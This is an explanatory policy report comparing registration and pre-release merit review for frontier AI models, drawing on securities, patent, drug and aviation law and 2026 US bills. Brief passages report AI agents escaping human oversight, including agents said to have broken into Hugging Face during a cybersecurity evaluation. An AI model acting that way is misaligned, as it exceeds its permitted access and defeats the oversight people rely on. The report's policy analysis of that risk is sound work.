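# Registration or Merit Review for Powerful AI Models

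## What registration and merit review are

Registration and merit review are two broad ways for governments to control a product that might do harm. Under registration, a company gives an authority information about itself or its product, which the authority enters in an official record. Under merit review, officials judge the product against a standard, such as safety or fairness, and may refuse it. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about which method suits these models. Some would begin with a register, while others would require a regulator's approval before anyone releases or even trains one.

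Most real systems fall somewhere between the two methods, so it is easier to think of a scale.

### The steps on the scale

The *formalities check* is the lowest level of scrutiny. A clerk checks whether the applicant has filled in the form, signed it and paid the fee, but does not evaluate what the filing describes. In a long technical filing, the part of this check that matters is the *completeness check*, in which the clerk confirms that there is a test report wherever the form requires one, but does not assess whether the test was any good.

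*Registration* is entry in an official record after only a check of this kind. Under an African regional agreement reproduced by ICT Policy Africa, for example, inventors register utility models (a lesser form of protection than a patent) at their own risk, with no guarantee of the invention's "reality, novelty or merits".

*Notification* means telling an authority about a product or activity. On its own, it differs little from registration. Adding a waiting period gives officials a chance to object before the product goes on sale, though whether they use it depends on how many staff they have and what the notice contains.

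In *merit review*, an official judges whether the product itself meets a substantive standard. Under *approval*, the company also may not go ahead until the official has made that judgement and said yes. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate frontier AI much as American officials certify aircraft, defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit consent. The regulator decides on the basis of experiments that demonstrate safety.

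Some systems fall between registration and merit review. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, describes offices that search for earlier inventions and publish the search report with the patent, but grant the patent without deciding whether the invention merits one. An AI regulator could similarly test a model and publish the results while leaving the developer free to release it.

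### Where the two terms come from

"Formalities" is a patent-office term. The British patent office's *Formalities Manual (online version)* has formalities examiners check applications against the "non-technical requirements" of patent law. These examiners handle inventors' names, priority dates and late claims, and pass requests to amend the technical description to a patent examiner. Their work is clerical, but they also issue refusals to applicants who do not comply. Part A of the European Patent Office's examination guidelines also uses the term in its title, *Guidelines for Formalities Examination*.

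"Merit review" comes from American state securities law. Kansas passed the first modern statute on share offerings in 1911, and other states followed. These statutes are known as blue-sky laws. *State Securities Regulation*, a Florida law review article, quotes a definition of merit regulation as the power to analyse an offering and decide "whether the securities are too speculative" for the public to buy.

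Congress took a different course in the Securities Act of 1933, which requires a company selling shares to disclose all the material information an investor would need (SEC, 1997). Staff at the federal Securities and Exchange Commission may comment on the disclosure and wait for amendments, but they do not consider whether the offering is a good one (SEC, 1997). Under Section 23 of the Act (*Unlawful representations*, 2019), registration does not mean that the commission has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to" a security, and anyone who tells a buyer otherwise breaks the law.

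About 40 states went beyond disclosure, by the SEC's count. Officials in those states could refuse to let a registration take effect if they were not satisfied that the offering was fair to investors. *Federalism to an Advantage* (Jennings, Childers and Kudla, 1986) describes the tests they applied under standards such as "fair, just and equitable". They checked whether insiders had bought too many shares cheaply and whether the sellers' commissions were excessive. Missouri and Wisconsin limited the share price to 25 times average annual earnings. Most merit regulators also kept a discretionary category for concerns such as whether the business was unlikely to succeed.

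Officials in these states turned down few offerings outright. According to Jennings and colleagues, most companies either negotiated terms that the official would accept or withdrew. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much a merit reviewer changes.

The usual example of merit review is Apple Computer's first public share sale, in December 1980. Cole (1980), in *An 'Orderly' Debut For Apple*, reported in the *New York Times* that Massachusetts officials had stopped the sale there as "too risky". The think tank R Street, in *If we had it to do over again, we would have barred Genentech*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from the day before the debut, which attributed the decision to state rules for "weeding out highfliers that don't have solid earnings foundations". At $22 a share, Apple's 54.2 million shares were worth about $1.19 billion, or roughly 100 times its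 latest annual profit of $11.7 million. A cap of 25 times that profit would have limited the price to about $5.40 a share.

R Street incorrectly lists Texas among the states where Apple did not even try to register. Cole quotes the state's director of securities registration, who thought the sale was "a close call" but whose office approved it after extensive review.

The episode illustrates a merit standard well. In both accounts, regulators objected to the risk of the shares, and neither account mentions any gap in Apple's disclosures. R Street takes the episode as a warning that regulators cannot predict the future, but one famous mistake is weak evidence for that, because people don't remember the worthless offerings that the same rules kept out. In 1996 Congress ended the states' power to review nationally traded securities on merit.

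### Five design choices

Where a regime falls on the scale depends on five choices that its drafters make, and they can make each one separately.

Officials must first decide whether a company files information about itself or about a particular model. A company filing identifies whom officials can contact or sue. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a proposal for national registers of frontier models, point out that ordinary corporate registration works this way, by naming an agent who can accept legal papers. Such a filing reveals little about what the company has built. The registers they propose would record each model's size, training computation, data, security measures and the developer's test results, along with an outline of its architecture. Developers would confirm or update the entries twice a year.

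The trigger is the event that creates the duty to file. McKernon and colleagues choose public deployment. *Certified Safe* has two triggers, one before any training run above a computation threshold and another before deployment. The difference matters because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, and a thief can steal it during that time. New York's rule is broad, and under the section that the State Senate publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure*, a large developer without a current filing may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state.

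The default rule determines what happens if the authority does not respond. *Certified Safe* recounts that under the American drug law of 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. An overworked office lets products through under such a deadline, but holds products back, including safe ones, when companies must wait for approval.

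People often confuse the default rule with the burden of proof, which determines who must show what. A law may require the developer to show that a model is safe, or officials to show that it is dangerous. A company may have to wait for permission without having to prove safety, as in federal share registration, which requires only disclosure. The burden matters most when the evidence is poor. If nobody has a reliable test for some danger, whoever bears the burden will usually lose, so by assigning it the drafters have in effect decided the case in advance.

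The last choice is whether the public can see the record. McKernon and colleagues want theirs to be "pragmatically confidential", to protect trade secrets and security. Federal share registration takes the opposite approach because its purpose is to put a prospectus in front of investors. A public record lets outsiders catch errors, but it also gives the company an official listing to cite, which customers may mistake for a seal of quality.

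### One model under four regimes

Suppose a company called Larch has trained a model, Larch 3, and wants to sell access to it from 1 March. Larch's own tests show that the model can give real help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Its safeguards block all but one in twenty requests for that help.

Under bare registration, a clerk reads the form and may only ask for a missing page or refuse an incomplete filing. The one-in-twenty figure goes into the record, and Larch 3 goes on sale on 1 March. If somebody later misuses the model, the filing gives investigators a dated record of what Larch knew.

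Now suppose officials have 90 days to review a model before its release, the same length as the American review period for new chemicals. Larch files on 1 December. A specialist reads the test results and may ask for the underlying logs. She may object to the release, but she has to find grounds within the 90 days, mostly in material that Larch chose to send. If another company's model keeps her busy until March, Larch 3 goes on sale before anyone has read the file.

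Under a third regime, officials compare a new model with an earlier one, as American regulators do with many medical devices. The official reads a side-by-side account of Larch 3 and Larch 2, which is already on sale, and may ask Larch to run the same tests on both. If both models let through one dangerous request in twenty, Larch 3 passes on that point, even if nobody ever judged whether that rate was acceptable. The official can refuse Larch 3 if it can do something Larch 2 could not, such as work unsupervised for days, because there is nothing to compare that ability with. Gradual change is harder to stop, because each new model can be a little riskier than the last and still look much like it.

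Full approval under the plan in *Certified Safe* would have started much earlier, because Larch would have needed authorisation to train the model. To get it, Larch would have submitted a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress, and verified safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would have listed requirements for deployment, and Larch would have planned experiments to meet each one. The official would then read the results and could require better evidence. The official could also refuse approval, either because one in twenty is too many or because the experiments are inconclusive. If the office were slow and had not decided by 1 March, Larch would have to wait.

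Larch's test results are the same in each case. Officials can register or compare models without deciding how many failures are too many, but a regulator who approves models has to set that number and defend it.

### Legal names and actual powers

A statute may call a procedure "registration" even when it involves merit review. Many American states adopted a model securities law of 1956 that used the name for three different procedures. According to the SEC, "registration by notification" was only a notice, generally for mature companies with sound earnings. "Registration by coordination" ran alongside the federal process. "Registration by qualification" meant a full review by the state, which in a merit state could end in refusal. Federal share registration also goes beyond registration in the sense used here, because staff may read and question the disclosure, and nobody may sell the shares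 until the commission declares the filing effective.

A submission may also count as "filed" only after officials accept it. Section 352-e of New York's law on securities offerings (as published by the New York State Senate) forbids any sale until the attorney general issues a letter stating that the offering "has been filed". The attorney general has 30 days to send either that letter or a list of deficiencies.

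Names that suggest closer scrutiny can also mislead. Something described as "examined" may have been checked only briefly. WIPO warns that a poor patent examination may mislead people more than no examination, because they expect an examined patent to be valid. The table therefore goes by what companies must do and what officials can do, whatever the law calls the process.

| Regime | What the company files | Trigger | If officials say nothing | Who must show what | Public record |
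|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues' AI register | Facts about each model | Public deployment | Release after registration | Developer reports facts only | Confidential |
| *Certified Safe* approval scheme | Plans, then experimental results | Large training run, then deployment | Developer waits | Developer shows safety | Deployment card, with files kept secure |
| EU chemical registration | Safety data on a substance | Making or importing a tonne a year | Company proceeds once the file is complete | Company supplies data, officials justify limits | Mostly public |
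| US new-chemical notice | Notice on one chemical | First manufacture or import | Company waits for a finding | Company sends existing data, officials judge risk | Public except trade secrets |
| US device clearance | Comparison with an earlier device | Sale | Company waits | Company shows equivalence | Summary public |
| US device approval | Clinical and technical evidence | Sale | Company waits | Company shows safety and effectiveness | Summary public |
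| Patent without examination | Description of an invention | Claim to an exclusive right | Grant once the form is in order | Owner and rivals argue validity in court | Public |
| Patent with examination | Description of an invention | Claim to an exclusive right | Applicant waits | Applicant answers the examiner's objections | Public |
| US federal share registration | Disclosure about company and offering | Public sale of shares | Company waits | Company discloses all material facts | Public |
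| State merit review of shares | Disclosure and terms of sale | Sale within the state | Company waits | Company satisfies officials on fairness | Public |

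## The case for registering first

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, asked governments to make developers register their most powerful systems. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the piece, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher. All three complained that officials knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

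Under their plan, each country would keep a register of models slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model. The law would forbid anyone, including customers, to deploy or use an unregistered model. They thought the United States might be able to start under existing laws, such as export controls.

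McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea into a detailed design in 2024. Neither proposal includes a safety standard that a model would have to meet.

### The argument

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. It starts from the claim that a state can't regulate what it can't see. States once mapped land and imposed surnames so that they could collect taxes, and Hadfield thinks they now need similar basic knowledge of AI. Older AI systems were easy to find because they sat inside a medical device or a bank's lending process, but general-purpose models have no such fixed place. They are also hard to test. Regulators can buy a car and crash it, but rebuilding a frontier model costs too much and depends on trade secrets. If regulators send test questions to a chatbot instead, they can't tell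 whether the company changed the model afterwards.

Registration also requires no agreement about what is safe. Hadfield points out that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, think AI threatens humanity's existence, while LeCun finds the idea ridiculous. A registrar, unlike a merit reviewer, would not have to take a side in that dispute. McKernon and colleagues add that licensing works in mature industries, where people understand the risks and how to reduce them, and that AI testing has not reached that stage. This is the strongest argument for registering first, although someone who fears the worst could use the same ignorance to argue for holding models back.

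It should also be easier to prove that a developer failed to register a model than that the model is dangerous. Hadfield and colleagues expected most honest developers to comply, which would make those who didn't stand out. But an official would still have to show that the unregistered model was large enough to require registration, and often only the developer has the figures to show this. This is much more of a problem with an obscure model than with a famous product, and the obscure model's developer may be exactly the person the register is meant to expose.

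Registration also gives the state a way to stop a model. Hadfield would punish commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, much as American employers face penalties if they don't check that a new hire may legally work. If officials suspended the registration, buyers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and suggests that software might check a model's registration status every time a customer's program uses the model.

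If a rival discovered that models like Larch 3, the imaginary model from the previous section, could do something far worse than Larch had tested for, officials could suspend Larch 3 the same day. They would still need to decide that the danger justified suspension, which is a judgement on the merits made after release. Suspension also works poorly on models whose *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are free to download. It could make a business stop using its copy, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

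Finally, legislators can base later rules on the registry. Hadfield hopes it will be the "seed crystal" for any agency that the evidence shows is needed. The registry's staff would learn the technology by reading filings, and legislators could write a rule for, say, every registered model trained on biological data and know whom it covered. Bullock (2026) defends a similar sequence called "radical optionality", which means avoiding over-regulation now while building the state's ability to regulate much more advanced systems later.

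### What developers would file

McKernon and colleagues suggest that a model should qualify if it passes any one of these thresholds:

- 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training;
- 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, a token being a small unit such as a word or part of one;
- 10¹² parameters (adjustable values inside the model) active while it runs;
- 10²³ operations, if the developer trained it mainly on data about a high-risk field, or if someone has shown that it makes work in that field easier. The fields include biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication.

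They chose these numbers to exclude every model released before 2024 and to catch the next generation. Developers could group similar models into a family and submit a full entry only for the most capable members. A new version would need its own full entry if, for example, it exceeded the family's largest model by 20%.

The table sets out the main things they want on file, with an assessment of how hard each would be to check.

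| Subject | What the developer reports | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal and trade names, company number, address, emergency contact, versions on sale | A clerk with access to company records |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can get the weights, data or code | A clerk, in most cases |
| Scale | Parameters and training computation to within 10%, amount of data to within 5% | An auditor inside the company |
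| Design and hardware | Type of architecture, kinds of layer, total computing capacity, cloud provider | A technical expert |
| Security | Protection for weights, training data and code | A security specialist, probably on site |
| Evaluations | Tests run, methods, scores, successful attacks on safeguards, risks found | A specialist, and a view on which results are acceptable |
| Use and monitoring | Main uses, what the developer watches after release and what triggers a response | A specialist with access to company logs |

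An office could collect the identity entries without forming any opinion of the model, because they are either right or wrong, but evaluation results require judgment. An official who reads that attackers got past a model's safeguards one time in twenty will want to know whether that is too often, and the proposed registry provides no way to decide. If the official does nothing, the government has a record of a danger it did not act on. If the official asks the developer for changes, the office has begun an informal merit review with no published standard and no right of appeal.

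McKernon and colleagues expect the registry to add requirements over time. They deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they recommend making evaluations a condition of registration once better evaluations exist. They also list licensing, outside audits and compulsory off-switches among the registry's possible later uses. Convergence Analysis, the research group behind the design, had already predicted in a 2024 review that governments would add safety assessments and regular monitoring reports to their registers. A company deciding whether to support registration alone should assume that more requirements will follow if the plan works.

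### What stays secret

Only approved officials would see most of the register. The public could find out little more than whether a given model was registered. McKernon and colleagues leave some of the most sensitive material out of the register, such as the location of data centres and the sources and copyright status of training data.

They also want registered developers to display a recognisable symbol or logo, which seems to be a mistake. They compare it to the padlock that a web browser shows beside a secure site, and at one point call it a "stamp of approval", although registration would not involve any approval. Their proposal also lacks a rule like the American ban on presenting registered shares as approved.

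A confidential register helps officials far more than it helps anyone else. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers, argues that a register's design shapes what kinds of oversight it allows and for whom. Researchers and journalists could not use confidential filings to correct a developer or press for a stronger law.

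### Borrowing from other industries

Much of the design comes from older regulations. Grouping models into families follows the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lets a company file once for a drug sold in several strengths. The split between public and secret entries resembles European chemical registration, under which anyone can look up a substance's hazard label but not how its maker produces it. Banks' duty to verify their customers' identities is another model for the duty on buyers. McKernon and colleagues base their approach to fines on European data protection law, where the maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

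These examples show that registers are common, but they are weaker evidence that a register works alone. McKernon and colleagues themselves note that American officials inspect the laboratories that register to handle dangerous pathogens and run background checks on key staff. European authorities evaluate chemical filings and require special authorisation for the most worrying substances. When such a system works, these additional checks may be the reason.

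### How Hadfield's position has changed

By February 2026 Hadfield had made the model registry one of three proposals. Another is a registry of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks, such as running an online shop, with little supervision. Unlike the model registry, it would be public, so that people could find out whom to sue when an agent breaks a contract. The idea has spread among legal scholars. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by Werbach in which basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, and a fuller tier records its function, its permissions and who is responsible for it.

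The third proposal, which Hadfield first published with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in 2019, is for "regulatory markets". The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make developing a bioweapon easier than existing methods do. Licensed private firms would compete to turn that outcome into tests, and every developer would have to satisfy one of these firms. In this report's terms, this is a form of merit review by private firms. Hadfield's objection is therefore to officials writing technical standards before anyone knows how to, and registration is meant to help private firms write them later.

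In the latest version, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that private registries issue agents with pseudonymous identifiers that work like licence plates. This would be quicker to set up because industry could start without a new law or agency, but it would lose much of what public registration provides. In February Hadfield had written that private schemes can manage relations only among their own members, so the law would need public registration to protect third parties. The off-switch also depended on a legal duty to check, whereas under the new proposal the other party to a transaction could choose whether to check.

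### Objections and replies

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), including Cuéllar, make the most thorough case against relying on registers. They doubt that officials could tell a good filing from an empty one, because many of a developer's claims need a detailed audit to verify. They cite American clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone even though penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day.

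McKernon and colleagues point in reply to fines and the duty on buyers. The trial figures suggest that fines achieve little if nobody imposes them. The duty on buyers is a better answer because it gives developers a commercial reason to register. But a buyer would check only that an entry exists, so the duty wouldn't make entries more accurate.

Thresholds also become outdated, including the one McKernon and colleagues propose. By their own figures, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months, which is an eight- to tenfold saving between September 2024, the date on their design, and December 2026. A developer could now match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 10²⁵, and so avoid the main threshold. Guha and colleagues add that fine-tuning or extra software can make a model more capable after officials have decided that it need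 not register. Lowering the threshold could overwhelm the office, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 120,000 models when they wrote, and even a small share of those could be too many to handle.

The usual reply is to keep revising the numbers, as McKernon and colleagues recommend. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts computation as a workable measure for now but wants definitions that change over time and focus on capabilities. Such definitions would track danger better, but the registrar would have to judge what a model can do before deciding whether it belongs on the register, and registration would be much less simple.

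A more serious weakness is that McKernon and colleagues make public release the trigger for registration. This spares developers from filing on experiments, but McKernon and colleagues admit that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if it escapes control during testing. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A register that begins at public release might have had no record of those agents. ARI (2026), in a blueprint for federal law, asks for government visibility into models that companies use internally, which now seems the better rule.

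Secrets in the register may also leak. McKernon and colleagues themselves cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed 22.1 million records. They propose collecting less information and guarding it well. But they also list test results among the information that could help criminals, and the register would still hold descriptions of successful attacks on each model's safeguards.

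The remaining objection is that a register could make stricter laws politically harder to pass. Guha and colleagues warn that rules designed without regard to compliance may end up as "window dressing". A legislature that has created a register can say it has dealt with AI, and companies can point to their filings when someone proposes a stricter law. Hadfield replies that an expert office that has collected evidence makes better law possible. Both could be right, since a register might improve a later law and also delay it. Drafters could reduce the delay by setting a date on which stronger powers take effect unless the legislature votes otherwise. Neither the 2023 proposal nor the 2024 design includes such a date.

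None of these objections is in itself an argument for merit review. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on Guha and colleagues' article, says that many of the problems with licensing also affect registration. A licensing office would need the same experts and definition of a frontier model as a registration office, plus a safety standard.

### Which disputes other industries can settle

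Several of these disagreements are about how companies and officials behave, and older registers have existed long enough to provide evidence. More than forty years of American chemicals notification should show whether an agency that receives filings with too little information later demands better ones. Legal scholars who favor registering most patents over examining every one have worked out what examination costs and how much of it is wasted. Public registers can also show whether customers mistake a listing for a seal of quality, and whether companies file honestly when nobody checks.

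Experience in other industries doesn't show whether training computation is a good predictor of danger, or whether software could reliably cut off a suspended model. It is also a poor guide to how quickly a filing goes out of date, because a developer can make a registered model more capable in an afternoon, while a registered chemical stays the same substance for decades.

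## The case for merit review before release

Supporters of approval agree with Hadfield that officials know too little about frontier models. But a register collects only what developers already know, and a developer who has never tested a model for some danger has nothing to report about it. Supporters argue that companies would run tests they now skip if they had to show a model was safe before selling it.

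Anderljung and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that copies of a model can spread widely. They wanted safety standards, a registration and reporting system, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licensing. Officials would learn from the register what companies were building, and could use licences to block models that fell short of the standards.

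OpenAI advocated licensing around that time, as the think tank CSIS recalls in *Toward a Federal Framework*, and *Certified Safe* lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters of approval. The federal government then began opposing the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Interest in approval returned in 2026 after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight. In September, ARI and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. They asked for compulsory, independent evaluation of models before companies release them or use them internally.

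### How a developer would get approval

*Certified Safe* takes most of its design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. The regulator sets the requirements and the developer plans the experiments, so both help design the tests.

The regulator and Larch might argue about how to test Larch 3, the imaginary model that can help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The regulator might require that the model give an untrained person no more help than a search engine does. Larch might propose giving the model to 40 students and a search engine to another 40, then comparing their written plans. An official could object that a test on students reveals little about what a determined attacker could do, and insist that Larch also pay specialists to spend a month trying to break the safeguards. A registration clerk never has this argument, because every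 company answers the same questions on a form. But Larch knows its model better than the official does, and could steer the choice of tests towards ones it expects to pass.

After training, Larch runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If they satisfy every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for legal use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe and secure afterwards. Without the card, Larch can't lawfully release the model, but it could strengthen the safeguards, or offer the model only to customers it has vetted, and try again. As with state reviews of share offerings, many of the regulator's objections would probably lead to changed terms rather than refusals.

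A regulator also needs a way to withdraw approval when new evidence appears. Under American drug law, for example, the FDA can withdraw approval of a drug that proves unsafe, but must first offer the company a hearing. If the danger is imminent, the health secretary can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

Neither power would do much about a model whose weights anyone can download. This makes review before release more valuable for open models than for others, because officials get only one chance to stop them. Open weights also make approval much harder to win. The developer can't monitor strangers' copies or stop them from removing the safeguards, so a careful reviewer would have to judge the model as if the safeguards were already gone. For the most capable open models, a strict approval law could amount to a ban. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous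 those models are, but legislators should openly decide whether to ban them and not leave that decision to a reviewer.

Critics also worry that companies would move abroad. A company could avoid the first stage of *Certified Safe*, authorisation to train, by training in another country. The rule on release is harder to escape because it can cover anyone who offers a model to Americans, just as foreign drug makers need the FDA's approval to sell in the United States. So this worry is a better argument against licensing training than against licensing sales. Still, a ban on American sales wouldn't stop a criminal overseas from using the model to attack American computers.

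*Certified Safe* points to the FAA's record as evidence that approval works. It counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. That record is impressive, but it omits two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Aviation regulators also learned what to test from decades of accidents, and AI regulators would have to write their first requirements without that experience.

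### Why a power to refuse produces evidence

In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, across the United States. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether the medicine was toxic. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* tells this story to explain why Congress in 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

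Massengill had tested the qualities a customer would notice. *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, describes how the agency's control over sales also gave it power over research. A company that needs permission to sell a drug has to run trials the agency will accept.

A duty to disclose has a weaker effect, as some invented figures show. Suppose a thorough test of Larch 3 costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $60 million to fix. On average, testing and fixing would cost Larch $8 million. If Larch skips the test, the same 10% chance of a flaw remains, but Larch pays only if the flaw later leads to lawsuits or lost customers. Unless it expects those to cost more than $80 million, skipping the test is cheaper, even if the flaw could do billions of dollars of damage to other people. A law that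 only requires Larch to report its tests doesn't change this calculation, because Larch can truthfully report that it ran none. If Larch needed approval to release the model, skipping the test would mean giving up all the revenue from it.

A disclosure law could order Larch to run the test. Larch might then run a cursory version, and officials would have to prove that it had broken the law while the model stayed on sale. A reviewer who can refuse approval can send the cursory version back, and Larch loses money every week until it produces a better one. The incentive argument depends mainly on the fact that delay loses Larch money under merit review but not under a disclosure law.

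The argument has limits, though. Larch has a reason to pass the reviewer's tests, but passing them shows the model is safe only if the tests are good. Larch has little reason to look for dangers the reviewer hasn't thought of, and may prefer not to find them before the review is over.

The incentive also disappears if the reviewer can't really hold a model back. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examined a framework that would require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office. CAISI could not block a release under that framework, and a developer could release its model if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The institute concluded that the rule would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A developer might benefit from sending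 confusing evidence that takes a long time to read.

CAISI is a small office to put in that position. Third Way, which argues for compulsory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, puts its budget at $15 million and considers this too little to assess models systematically. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so the whole budget comes to about $3 million per lab. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training one leading model at over $100 million in 2024 and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027.

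Without a deadline, the same shortage of reviewers would delay safe models and even new versions that fix security flaws. Legislators could let developers release urgent fixes and have them reviewed afterwards, and could charge applicants fees to pay for more reviewers. Delay is a serious drawback of requiring approval, but because there are so few developers to review, more funding could reduce it more easily than in most industries.

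Developers who don't need to sell the model are harder to deal with. Some can earn a great deal by using it themselves, for instance to write software or do research, so a ban on sales gives them little reason to produce evidence. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, as the first of its five main challenges. An approval law that applied only to public release would have the same gap as McKernon and colleagues' register.

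### Where AI fits the drug model badly

Carpenter is more cautious about applying the FDA's methods to AI than the incentive argument might suggest. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) identifies several ways frontier AI is a poor match for approval regulation.

Defining the product under review is hard, because a developer can alter an approved model as easily as a registered one. Requiring a new review for every change would bring the office more applications than it could handle, but if no change requires one, the approved version will soon be one that nobody uses. An outdated approval is worse than an outdated register entry, because it gives legal permission for a model that officials never judged, while the entry misinforms them.

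A reviewer may also face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put reliable odds on an outcome or even list all the outcomes. Researchers can count how many patients in a drug trial suffer a side effect, but they can't run a trial to count how often a model will cause a catastrophe that has never happened. *Certified Safe* runs into the same problem when it discusses how to list every requirement and find a reliable experiment for each.

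Supporters of registration and of approval can both cite this uncertainty in their favour. Because of it, a reviewer's decision would often depend on how much unexplained risk the public should accept. Elected legislators are better placed than test engineers to set that limit.

Carpenter and Ezell's other two concerns are about who suffers the harm and who causes it. Most of a drug's side effects fall on the patients who take it, whereas an AI model can harm people who have never used it. Several companies may also share responsibility, with one training the model, another adapting it and a third building the product that customers see. Approval of the original model covers only the first company's work. A reviewer could set conditions on later uses, but would also need other rules, such as liability for the companies that adapt models.

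The two authors think regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and by improving tests, so they don't rule out approval. *Certified Safe* similarly calls for urgent work on evaluation, conditions for release and ways to track the computers used for training, so that approval can work in the future. The most detailed plan for approval therefore also called for time to prepare. That is close to Hadfield's position, but the plan differs from hers on what should happen to dangerous models in the meantime.

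### The bills before Congress

Congress began to consider stronger powers in the autumn of 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A Senate bill that opponents blocked in the same month would have required that officials get access to new models 45 days before release. That is half the time American officials have to review a new chemical, and access alone would let them examine a model but not block it.

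Two more ambitious measures followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave states free to pass stronger laws.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the closer of the two to approval in the strict sense, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as relying on independent verification organisations for testing. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot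 Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

If developers choose and pay their private testers, strict testers may lose business to lenient ones. The licensed firms in Hadfield's regulatory markets could face the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five labs to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry. That seems right as long as there are so few labs and Congress pays for the staff.

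The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require merit review before release. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties.

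Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, even though they describe only MONITOR as a full licensing regime. A power to block models is weaker than an approval requirement in one respect, because the secretary has to act to stop a model. But the SAFE AI Act covers internal use, where a ban on sales has little effect. It would also let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI development. A review of finished models could not ban fully automated AI research, but according to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could in effect do so under the Act.

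### Capture and political control

The fear that large companies would use licensing to keep out rivals dates from when OpenAI supported licensing. A fixed cost of a few million dollars matters little to a company that spends hundreds of millions on training, but it could ruin a small company. A high threshold exempts small companies for now. But as training becomes cheaper, more of them will be able to build models dangerous enough to need review, and Congress would have to choose between exempting them and burdening them.

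More recent evidence suggests that large developers may push for weaker law instead. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. This is one commentator's reading of a draft, but a leading developer that wanted licensing to keep out competitors would have had little reason to write such a bill.

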